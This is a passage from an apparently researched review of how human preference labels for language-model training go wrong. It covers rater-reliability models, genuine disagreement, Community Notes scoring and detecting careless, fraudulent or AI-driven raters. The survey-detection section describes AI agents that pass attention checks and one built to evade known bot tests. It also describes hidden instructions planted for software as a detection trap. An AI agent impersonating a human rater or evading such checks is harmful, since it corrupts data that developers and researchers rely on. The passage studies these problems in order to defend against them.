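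| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improved 22 of these 24 results. Most gains were between one and three points, and the largest came from SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had produced very poor results. Even with RGPO, that Llama model won only 26.1 per cent of its Arena-Hard comparisons, compared with 36.9 per cent for the original Llama. Every Qwen model trained on HelpSteer2 also scored below the original Qwen's 49.1 on AlpacaEval. In these cases RGPO reduced the harm done by training but did not eliminate it.

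The researchers used a single random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The direction of the effect is consistent enough that luck probably doesn't explain all of it, but a one-point gain in a single row means little.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better labels, not from the weights. In a test with Llama and DPO on MultiPref, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time:

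| Version | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Agreement weights without the estimated labels | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels without the agreement weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The rescaling also mattered. With raw agreement as the weight, so that a 3–2 split counted for almost nothing, the AlpacaEval score fell back to 35.5. Raising λ to 3, which puts all the weights between 0.50 and 0.66, gave the best AlpacaEval score, 39.1, though Arena-Hard slipped to 45.2. Nearly equal weights therefore did about as well as more varied ones, which suggests that weighting by agreement helps modestly at most.

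Much of the gain may simply come from RGPO discarding more contested pairs. An equal vote marked 12 per cent of MultiPref's pairs as ties, while the Dawid-Skene step marked 29 per cent. RGPO therefore trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200, or 19 per cent fewer. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO also cut training time per epoch by about 19 per cent. They partly credit the weights, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain the cut.

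RGPO was compared with a filter based on raters' own confidence, which scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval and 45.2 on Arena-Hard. But this filter removed only 4 per cent of the individual labels. A better test would discard the same number of pairs as RGPO does, starting with those that had the closest votes. If that worked as well as RGPO, developers wouldn't need to estimate anyone's reliability.

HelpSteer2 raises a similar doubt because it doesn't identify who supplied each label. The researchers treated the first label in every record as the work of one rater, the second as the work of another, and so on for six positions. They found systematic differences between the positions, but each position may combine labels from many people, so a developer can't use its score to decide which of them to trust.

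### Methods that don't need to know the rater

Some methods make training more resistant to bad labels without asking who supplied them. A robust version of DPO by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan assumes that a known fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round, and corrects the loss (the training error) on each pair:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

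If mistakes are random, their effects cancel on average, and the corrected loss equals the loss on perfectly labelled data. Liu and colleagues briefly describe other versions of DPO that train the model to do well even under the worst errors within some limit.

These methods work when each pair has only one label, and they don't require a developer to store raters' identities. But they apply the same correction to labels from good and bad raters. If half the labels come from raters who are right 95 per cent of the time and half from raters who are right 65 per cent of the time, ε is 0.2 for everyone. The developer also has to guess ε, and the cancellation fails if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as a general preference for longer answers.

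Huang and colleagues mention robust methods but didn't test RGPO against them, so their results don't show whether identifying raters is better than simply allowing for some wrong labels.

### When do reliability estimates fail?

Raters with few labels get unstable scores. In MultiPref, most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some fell below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. A confusion matrix for three labels contains six separate quantities, and ten votes are too few to estimate them well. A low score may therefore mean that a rater's reliability is unknown, even though it looks like evidence that the rater is unreliable. An F in the Admiralty Code can be misread in the same way.

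One remedy is to start every rater with a small imaginary record, as with new websites. Passonneau and Carpenter do this by adding a fraction of a label to each entry of the confusion matrix. But no such adjustment helps the Dawid-Skene method if each item has only one label, because there is no other label to compare it with. Huang and colleagues note that very few public preference datasets have several labels for each pair.

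The difficulty of the items a rater receives can also distort their score. Huang and colleagues say their method doesn't unfairly penalise raters who receive many ambiguous pairs. That seems too optimistic, because their confusion matrices, unlike GLAD, don't separately account for how hard each item is.

The method becomes overconfident when raters share mistakes, just as truth discovery goes wrong when sources copy claims from each other. If three raters follow the same misleading instruction, the method treats their votes as independent, although together they provide little more evidence than one vote.

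A mistaken majority is worse still. Suppose a vet who is right 95 per cent of the time correctly says that grapes are dangerous for dogs, and three ordinary raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time wrongly say that they are safe. The model gives odds of 64 to 19 for "safe", a probability of 77 per cent. If this happens often, the vet's own score will fall too, just as the careful website's score fell when careless copies outvoted it.

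If most raters are wrong about most items, the method can get the labels backwards. Passonneau and Carpenter write that with too many hostile raters the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". This can happen because swapping "safe" and "dangerous" throughout, and reversing every confusion matrix to match, explains the votes exactly as well. The method normally reaches the right version because it starts from the majority vote, so it reaches the wrong one when the majority is wrong.

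Gold questions can prevent this, because the developer can fix their labels and let the method estimate the rest. Raykar and Yu's algorithm allows for known labels. The gold questions have to cover the subjects on which raters might be wrong, though, since a rater's score on capital cities is little evidence of their accuracy on grapes. Giving each of MultiPref's 227 raters 100 gold questions in each of ten subjects would take 227,000 answers, more than five times as many as the whole dataset contains.

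## Is a rater who disagrees unreliable?

Dawid and Skene's method treats every disagreement as evidence of a mistake. That is reasonable when raters are deciding whether grapes are safe for dogs. But two raters who prefer different condolence letters may both be reliable, or one may have no real preference and have picked a letter only because the task required an answer.

A developer should correct a mistake, record a real difference between raters, and discard an answer that expresses no preference. But the developer can't tell from a three-to-two vote alone which of these caused the split.

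### Mistakes, differences and empty answers

The case for treating disagreement as error is strongest when one answer is plainly better. Anyone in the PRISM dataset who preferred an answer naming Jacob Zuma, rather than Cyril Ramaphosa, as the current South African president would have been wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved on every benchmark when trained on verified comparisons collected under clear rules. When the researchers added pairs with opposite preferences, the models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting.

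However, the comparisons in several of those benchmarks also had clear winners, so the results don't show what happens when people want different things. The paper acknowledges that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues for treating disagreement between raters as real difference. It cites research showing that raters may differ in their values or interpret the same words differently, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer blunt medical advice and 40 per cent always prefer gentle advice. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the blunt answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if every rater found the answers almost equally good and chose the blunt one 60 per cent of the time. When raters are split into two groups, though, a model trained on that score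 will consistently disappoint the 40 per cent who prefer gentle advice.

The third position is that some responses don't express a preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

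Some people form an opinion while answering, so the wording of the question can change it. For example, people choose differently when a treatment's "90 per cent survival rate" is described as a "10 per cent mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences, but they worry more about questions of harm, politics and emotional support.

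### Do raters agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal, with four main types. The examples are scores out of 100 that one rater gave the same answer on different occasions.

| Type of response | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
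| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, the researchers suggest not only repeating and rewording questions but also swapping the order of the two answers and comparing a rater's responses to several questions on one subject. The basic measure is simple:

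consistency = repeated items answered the same way / all repeated items

On a 100-point scale, "the same way" could mean within 15 points.

In PRISM, researchers found 44 cases in which a rater gave two scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. The share of raters found to be inconsistent depends on the number of comparisons, since almost anyone will be inconsistent at least once if they answer enough questions. In the main text, the researchers report large inconsistencies for more than 5 per cent of raters. In an appendix, they searched much more widely and found at least one for 99 per cent of the PRISM raters they could test.

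Their second dataset was from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of requests that meant the same thing. In three such pairs, 16.7 per cent of the raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

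The two reactor requests may not be equivalent, though. The raters gave them average scores of 80 and 65, perhaps because only the first mentions ignoring alarms. A pair of requests about finding flaws in software provides better evidence. Those averaged 48 and 49, so neither wording seemed worse overall, yet 22 per cent of the raters scored the two requests more than 30 points apart.

### Did removing inconsistent raters correct the data?

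According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests and moved average ratings by over 13 points. The appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal, removing the less consistent one moves the overall average by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

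The figure of 18.6 per cent comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Of the 150 verdicts, 17 (11.3 per cent) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone. Another 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent figure seems to add the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent.

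The definition of inconsistency is a bigger problem. For this analysis, the researchers didn't use repeated questions or reworded pairs. They grouped different requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if that rater's requests were grouped at random

But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests with different levels of harm. A rater who judged only by topic, giving every weapons request 90 and every privacy request 30, would have an inconsistency of 0. A rater who read closely and gave the mild requests on both topics 10 and the dangerous ones 90 would have an inconsistency of about 1, as would someone who clicked at random. Removing raters with high inconsistency could therefore remove some of the most careful people along with the careless ones.

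The less consistent raters also judged the requests less harmful on average. They may really be more tolerant, in which case removing them changed whose views counted. But noise could produce the same pattern, because someone who answers at random averages about 50 and will look permissive next to careful raters who average 65.

Raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted their inconsistency, so the removal probably didn't exclude one recognisable group. It could still have excluded tolerant people from every group. Asking the removed raters the same questions again would test this. If their lenient ratings stayed much the same, those ratings would reflect real views. If the ratings varied widely, removing these raters probably corrected the data. Nobody has done this with PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether removing such raters would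 produce a better reward model.

### How much does a rater's background explain?

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is partly structured and not simply noise. They recorded the raters' age, education, politics and experience of online abuse, and tested their values and empathy. People who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more tended to rate requests as more harmful. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to rate them as less harmful.

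They are right that there is a pattern, but it is weak. Raters' traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3 per cent. Even if we set that part aside, the traits and their combinations account for only about a tenth of the rest. (This is a rough figure, because the percentages come from separate statistical models.)

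The remaining variation could come from carelessness, or from values and experiences that the researchers didn't record. The dataset has no repeated questions, so we can't tell these causes apart. Another dataset, DICES, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a diverse group of people. Its creators also found that demographic factors predicted disagreement, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026).

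### Why did three psychiatrists disagree?

Expert raters also disagree. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together, then separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or random error. They consider an ICC below 0.40 poor. The eight ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the table shows four of them with each psychiatrist's average score.

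| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Averaging several raters' scores gives a more stable result:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

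The ICC for all the ratings together was 0.269, so the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525. Reaching 0.75, which the researchers call excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for the boundaries ratings alone. But a stable average can still be a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would endorse.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that further training wouldn't remove the disagreement.

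Psychiatrist C gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2 for boundaries because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A developer could split the boundaries rating into two factual questions, whether the answer says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They might still disagree about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but the developer would know that this was the dispute.

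In the researchers' published rubric, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm. Unless they reversed the scale, C's high scores mean that C saw the least danger, yet the researchers take them to mean that C saw the most.

The psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicidal thoughts than on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the difference was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it shows that experts can disagree badly, but not that they usually do. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we also don't know how consistently they would have rated the same answer again.

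### How can repeated questions separate noise from disagreement?

Suppose two raters each slip up on 10 per cent of comparisons at random. If they answer the same comparisons twice, each will agree with their own earlier choices 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they have the same preferences, they will also agree with each other 82 per cent of the time. If they agree with each other only 60 per cent of the time, we can estimate q, the share of comparisons on which their preferences really differ:

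0.60 = 0.82 × (1 − q) + 0.18 × q

The 0.18 is the chance that exactly one of the two raters makes a mistake, which makes raters with opposite preferences appear to agree. Solving the equation gives a q of about 0.34, so their preferences differ on roughly a third of the comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that many repeats give only a rough estimate, as does a short set of gold questions.

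Repeats also can't detect a stable misunderstanding. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both may be consistent. The developer would have to ask them what they mean by the word.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow how raters read pairs of answers. Raters tended to agree more when they re-read and less when they took long or looping paths through the text. Raters who read less of an answer didn't disagree more, so skimming doesn't seem to explain the disagreement in that dataset.

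### Recording disagreement instead of averaging it

A developer can also keep all the raters' responses and train a reward model to predict their spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests models that predict an average score and a standard deviation for each answer. If scores follow a bell curve, then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((average for A − average for B) / combined spread)

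Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A 60 per cent vote fits both a gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 and a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The developer therefore can't distinguish near-indifference from deep division using votes alone, and needs other evidence, such as a separate rating of each answer.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ratings in which people choose between two answers and also label how good each one is. If a rater prefers the answer they labelled worse, the researchers discard the sample as an error. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of their samples had this contradiction. If two raters prefer the same answer but one labels the other answer "normal" and the other labels it "bad", the researchers keep both labels. This is a useful way to find errors without assuming that everyone has the same values, but the disagreements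 they describe are about how good the answers are, not which one is better.

Another approach is to model groups of raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. If 70 younger raters call a joke harmless and 30 older raters call it offensive, the Dawid-Skene method may mark the older raters as unreliable, while a group model can record both answers. On artificial data, *NUTMEG* recovered the correct answers better than traditional methods. It may help less when backgrounds explain as little as they did in PluriHarms.

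Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, so that developers can label each rating with it. They also suggest that the most disputed cases go to a human or get a more cautious response from the model. A model usually has to give one answer, so someone still has to decide which view it follows.

### What do opponents agree on?

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and others rate each note 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula:

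predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness, i_n, is what remains after accounting for these other terms. The algorithm estimates these numbers from the ratings alone, and its basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

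Suppose μ is 0.2 and no rater is unusually generous or harsh. Nine raters with a viewpoint of +1 call a note helpful, and one with a viewpoint of −1 calls it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9, but the ratings fit an i_n of only 0.3 and an f_n of 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The algorithm doesn't publish the note, and more support from the same side wouldn't help. If all ten raters had found the note helpful, i_n would be 0.8 and f_n would be 0, so it would appear. (This leaves out the penalties that the real algorithm uses to keep its estimates small.)

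A developer could score a model's answers in the same way, using i_n as the reward. The minority would then have more influence than in a majority vote. But both sides may share a misconception, and a correct note about a partisan issue may never persuade the other side.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard checked 189 posts with false claims about the American midterm elections and found no note on 176 of them. The report doesn't give the number of these posts that had a proposed note, so the algorithm may not be the cause of all 176 missing notes.

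Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated raters. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. In more realistic simulations, where the average rater rated less than 1 per cent of the notes, it withheld more than 40 per cent of the helpful ones under every condition tested, even when all the raters were honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of the notes it published were unhelpful. Preference datasets may have the same problem, because most raters see only a small share of the comparisons.

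The algorithm also doesn't distinguish careful raters from careless ones when it scores a note. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that it adjusts each rating for the rater's generosity and viewpoint, then calculates:

helpfulness of a note = sum of its adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + λ)

The constant λ pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Every rater has the same weight in the sum.

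Another weakness is that the algorithm places everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X does this "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as it collects more data. People who disagree about politics may still share a religion or a nationality, so their agreement may not represent everyone. The three psychiatrists' priorities wouldn't fit neatly on one line either.

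Even Community Notes treats some disagreement as unreliability. A separate filter removes raters whose ratings often differ from the algorithm's final decisions. This filter could therefore remove an honest rater with unusual views along with someone who deliberately votes down good notes.

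## How are careless, automated or dishonest feedback providers detected?

A dishonest rater and an honest one with unusual views may give answers that look the same, so a developer needs evidence of how each rater works to remove only the dishonest one. The table shows the evidence that can reveal four kinds of failure, along with an innocent explanation for each.

| Failure | Evidence that can reveal it | Innocent explanation |
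|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Failed gold questions, or contradictory answers to a repeated question | The questions were confusing |
| Answers written by a language model | Pasted text, unnatural typing, or obedience to hidden instructions | The rater wrote the answer in another program |
| False identity or credentials | Mismatched documents, a failed video interview, or many accounts on one network | Several raters share a home or office |
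| Strategic or malicious feedback | Choices that consistently favour one outcome | The rater sincerely holds that view |

Strategic feedback is the hardest to detect because the rater may be attentive, human and correctly identified.

### How many people use language models?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts, then used a classifier trained to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's. The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 summaries (46 per cent) to a model, or 15 (33 per cent) with a stricter cut-off.

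The classifier had been 99 per cent accurate in testing, but the sample was small, at 46 summaries, and the confidence intervals run from 20 to 61 per cent. Summarising is also an unusually tempting task to give to a chatbot.

Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, using MTurk and Prolific, a similar platform popular with academics. They flagged people for possible model use if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per written question, or admitted using a model. In the basic survey, they flagged 8 per cent of people on Prolific and 84 per cent on MTurk. They couldn't confirm that any particular answer came from a model, and some people may have "admitted" using one by clicking at random.

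Every participant had an approval rating above 98 per cent from earlier work, but this shows only that previous customers accepted the work, perhaps without noticing who or what wrote it.

A filter for rushed work would also have missed many of the flagged people, because they didn't finish faster than the others. A simple reading question was more useful, since 67 per cent of flagged people answered it correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the rest. The flagged people may have used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.

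Copying or pasting is weak evidence by itself. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of Prolific participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. But people also copy unfamiliar words to look them up.

Prevention is difficult too. Xu and Malkin flagged none of 50 people on Prolific for AI use after asking them not to use it, compared with four of 50 without the request, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29 per cent of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

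Checking raters against trained human coders may even favour raters who use a model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdsourced raters agreed with the coders less. A developer who kept only the raters closest to the coders could therefore keep someone who copied a model's labels and dismiss someone who labelled the data themselves.

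### Can a test tell an AI agent from a person?

An AI agent can complete a whole survey by operating the web browser. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks.

How common such agents are is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a model, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain platform accounts without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

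Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents, on participants from seven platforms, and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and few people:

- a check for typing that was too fast or too even, or for suspicious pasting;
- a question in several parts that a machine can answer but most people can't;
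- an instruction in transparent text, visible only to software, to choose an unlikely option;
- a similar hidden instruction to write something unlikely;
- reCAPTCHA, a Google tool that looks for automated behaviour.

All the commercial agents with simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests. So did five of the 211 people, a false-positive rate of 2.4 per cent. The rate may be slightly higher for new people, because the researchers chose the tests partly by how well these 211 did on them. People working unsupervised at home may also look things up or paste text more often.

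On Prolific, 12 of 200 participants failed. If all 200 had been honest, we would still expect about five to fail, so a developer who dismissed all 12 might well dismiss several honest people.

An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests passed the four it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, so nobody would profit from using it on a survey that paid $1. But expert rating work pays more. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes mathematics tasks advertised at $50 an hour. At that rate, 22.5 minutes is worth $18.75.

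*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 people, found far fewer agents. Prolific funded the study and made its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI in a test and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A tool that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people would still have a 29 per cent chance of flagging none of the 124.

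Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, objected to Prolific's financial interest and said outsiders couldn't verify the results without access to the tool. The responses the tool flagged were mostly poor, whereas real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure, so many of the flagged responses probably came from older, simpler bots.

The table compares the four studies. Their rates differ partly because they measured different things.

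| Study | What it flagged | MTurk (per cent) | Other platforms (per cent) | False positives among known humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries that resembled ChatGPT's | 33–46 | not tested | rare in testing (99 per cent accuracy) |
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting, or an admission | 84 | 8 | not measured |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failure on any of five tests | 41 | 6–20 | 5 of 211 |
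| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Signs of an automated browser | 11–16 | 1 or less | 0 of 124 |

All four studies found a serious problem on MTurk, which announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The rates on other platforms are less certain, and tests without a human baseline can cause false alarms. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges that patterns in response times weren't enough to establish its researchers' earlier suggestion that bots might have entered one of their Prolific studies.

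None of these studies measured AI use in commercial preference data. A rater who picks the better of two answers may leave only a click, so the developer has no typing to analyse unless it also asks for a written reason.

### Who is the rater, and who hired them?

Some apparent bots are people pretending to live somewhere else. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, and his colleagues. They showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English to MTurk participants with a history of providing poor data. The participants used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, 96 per cent of the time.

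A word like this suggests where someone learned English but doesn't prove where they live. Video interviews provided stronger evidence that the suspected bots were people abroad, many of whom spoke little English. Litman also found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook, so checking someone's identity at registration doesn't show who is using the account later.

Companies that supply raters describe elaborate checks. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie on its Connect platform. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company uses "bank-grade ID verification", runs more than 50 checks before people can take part, and compensates customers if a study turns out to contain an AI agent. These are the companies' claims about their own services, and a document check can't show whether someone who claims to be a doctor has medical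 knowledge.

A skills test is more direct. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with its own researchers. Such a test removes people who can't follow the instructions, but it can also remove capable people whose judgment differs from the company's.

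The developer should also audit the finished work, because a few bad raters can have little effect on a company's average. Suppose a company has 100 raters who each answer the same number of two-option questions. Ninety-five are right 90 per cent of the time and five click at random. The company's average accuracy is then 88 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from 90 per cent with a random sample of 200 answers.

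If the developer instead checks 20 answers from each rater and requires 15 correct, about 98 per cent of random clickers and only 1 per cent of the good raters will fail. That takes 2,000 checks instead of 200, and the company has to give each rater a stable identifier, which need not be a name.

Subcontracting makes such audits harder because another company may hold the records of who did the work. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that platforms with their own pool of participants supplied better human data than marketplaces drawing on many sources. This difference was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or AI help. The result favors Prolific, which sponsored the study and runs its own pool, but Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific.

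A developer also needs to decide what happens after a rater fails a check. In one second-hand report, circe says a friend worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, until it deactivated his account for an unspecified violation. Companies have a reason to keep their tests secret, because an agent that knew them could evade them. But a test with a false-positive rate of 2.4 per cent would flag about 240 out of 10,000 honest raters, and those raters can't correct the mistake if nobody tells them what they supposedly did.

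### How do working conditions affect the answers?

Raters may also do poor work because the job makes good work difficult. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. AWU-CWA, the union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, both campaign on these issues.

The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three more hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when none were available. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's pay to about $13.60 an hour, and eight to about $11.75.

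More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Also, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A rushed or undertrained rater may fail gold questions just as a careless one does, but replacing the rater won't help if the next person gets the same instructions and deadline.

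The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. Raters who don't know how reviewers will score them have a reason to guess what reviewers want instead of giving their own judgment. Payment rules can have a similar effect. circe's friend earned nothing if the model solved his mathematics question too quickly. This rewarded him for finding questions that the model got wrong, whether or not they were useful for training.

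The survey recorded workers' opinions, not their error rates, so it can't show how much accuracy would improve with better pay or more time. People with complaints may also have been more willing to take part.

A dispute over an earlier study suggests that poor survey conditions can easily be mistaken for fraud. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Webb and Tangney concluded in 2022 that fewer than 3 per cent of their MTurk responses came from humans. Justin Sulik replied that people often fail attention checks too, and that the survey was long, boring and poorly paid.

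An experiment that varied pay would provide better evidence. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants that may help explain when people use AI. It is due to run until the end of December 2026.

### How can a developer reward honesty without an answer key?

Gold questions can reward accuracy, but no answer key can show which condolence letter a rater really prefers. Peer prediction instead pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on a version with a bonus and a penalty:

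score = how often two raters agree on the same question − how often one rater's answer matches the other's answer to a different question

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers are safe, and two honest raters each label 80 per cent of them correctly, with independent mistakes. They agree on 68 per cent of the answers. Someone who always clicks "safe" without reading agrees with an honest rater on 74 per cent, so paying raters for simple agreement would reward this person more than an honest rater.

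The penalty removes this advantage. If we compare the honest raters' answers to different questions, they match 61.5 per cent of the time. The lazy rater's answers still match an honest rater's 74 per cent of the time. At $1 per net agreement over 100 questions, the expected payments are:

- honest rater: 68 − 61.5 = 6.5, or $6.50
- lazy rater: 74 − 74 = 0, or nothing

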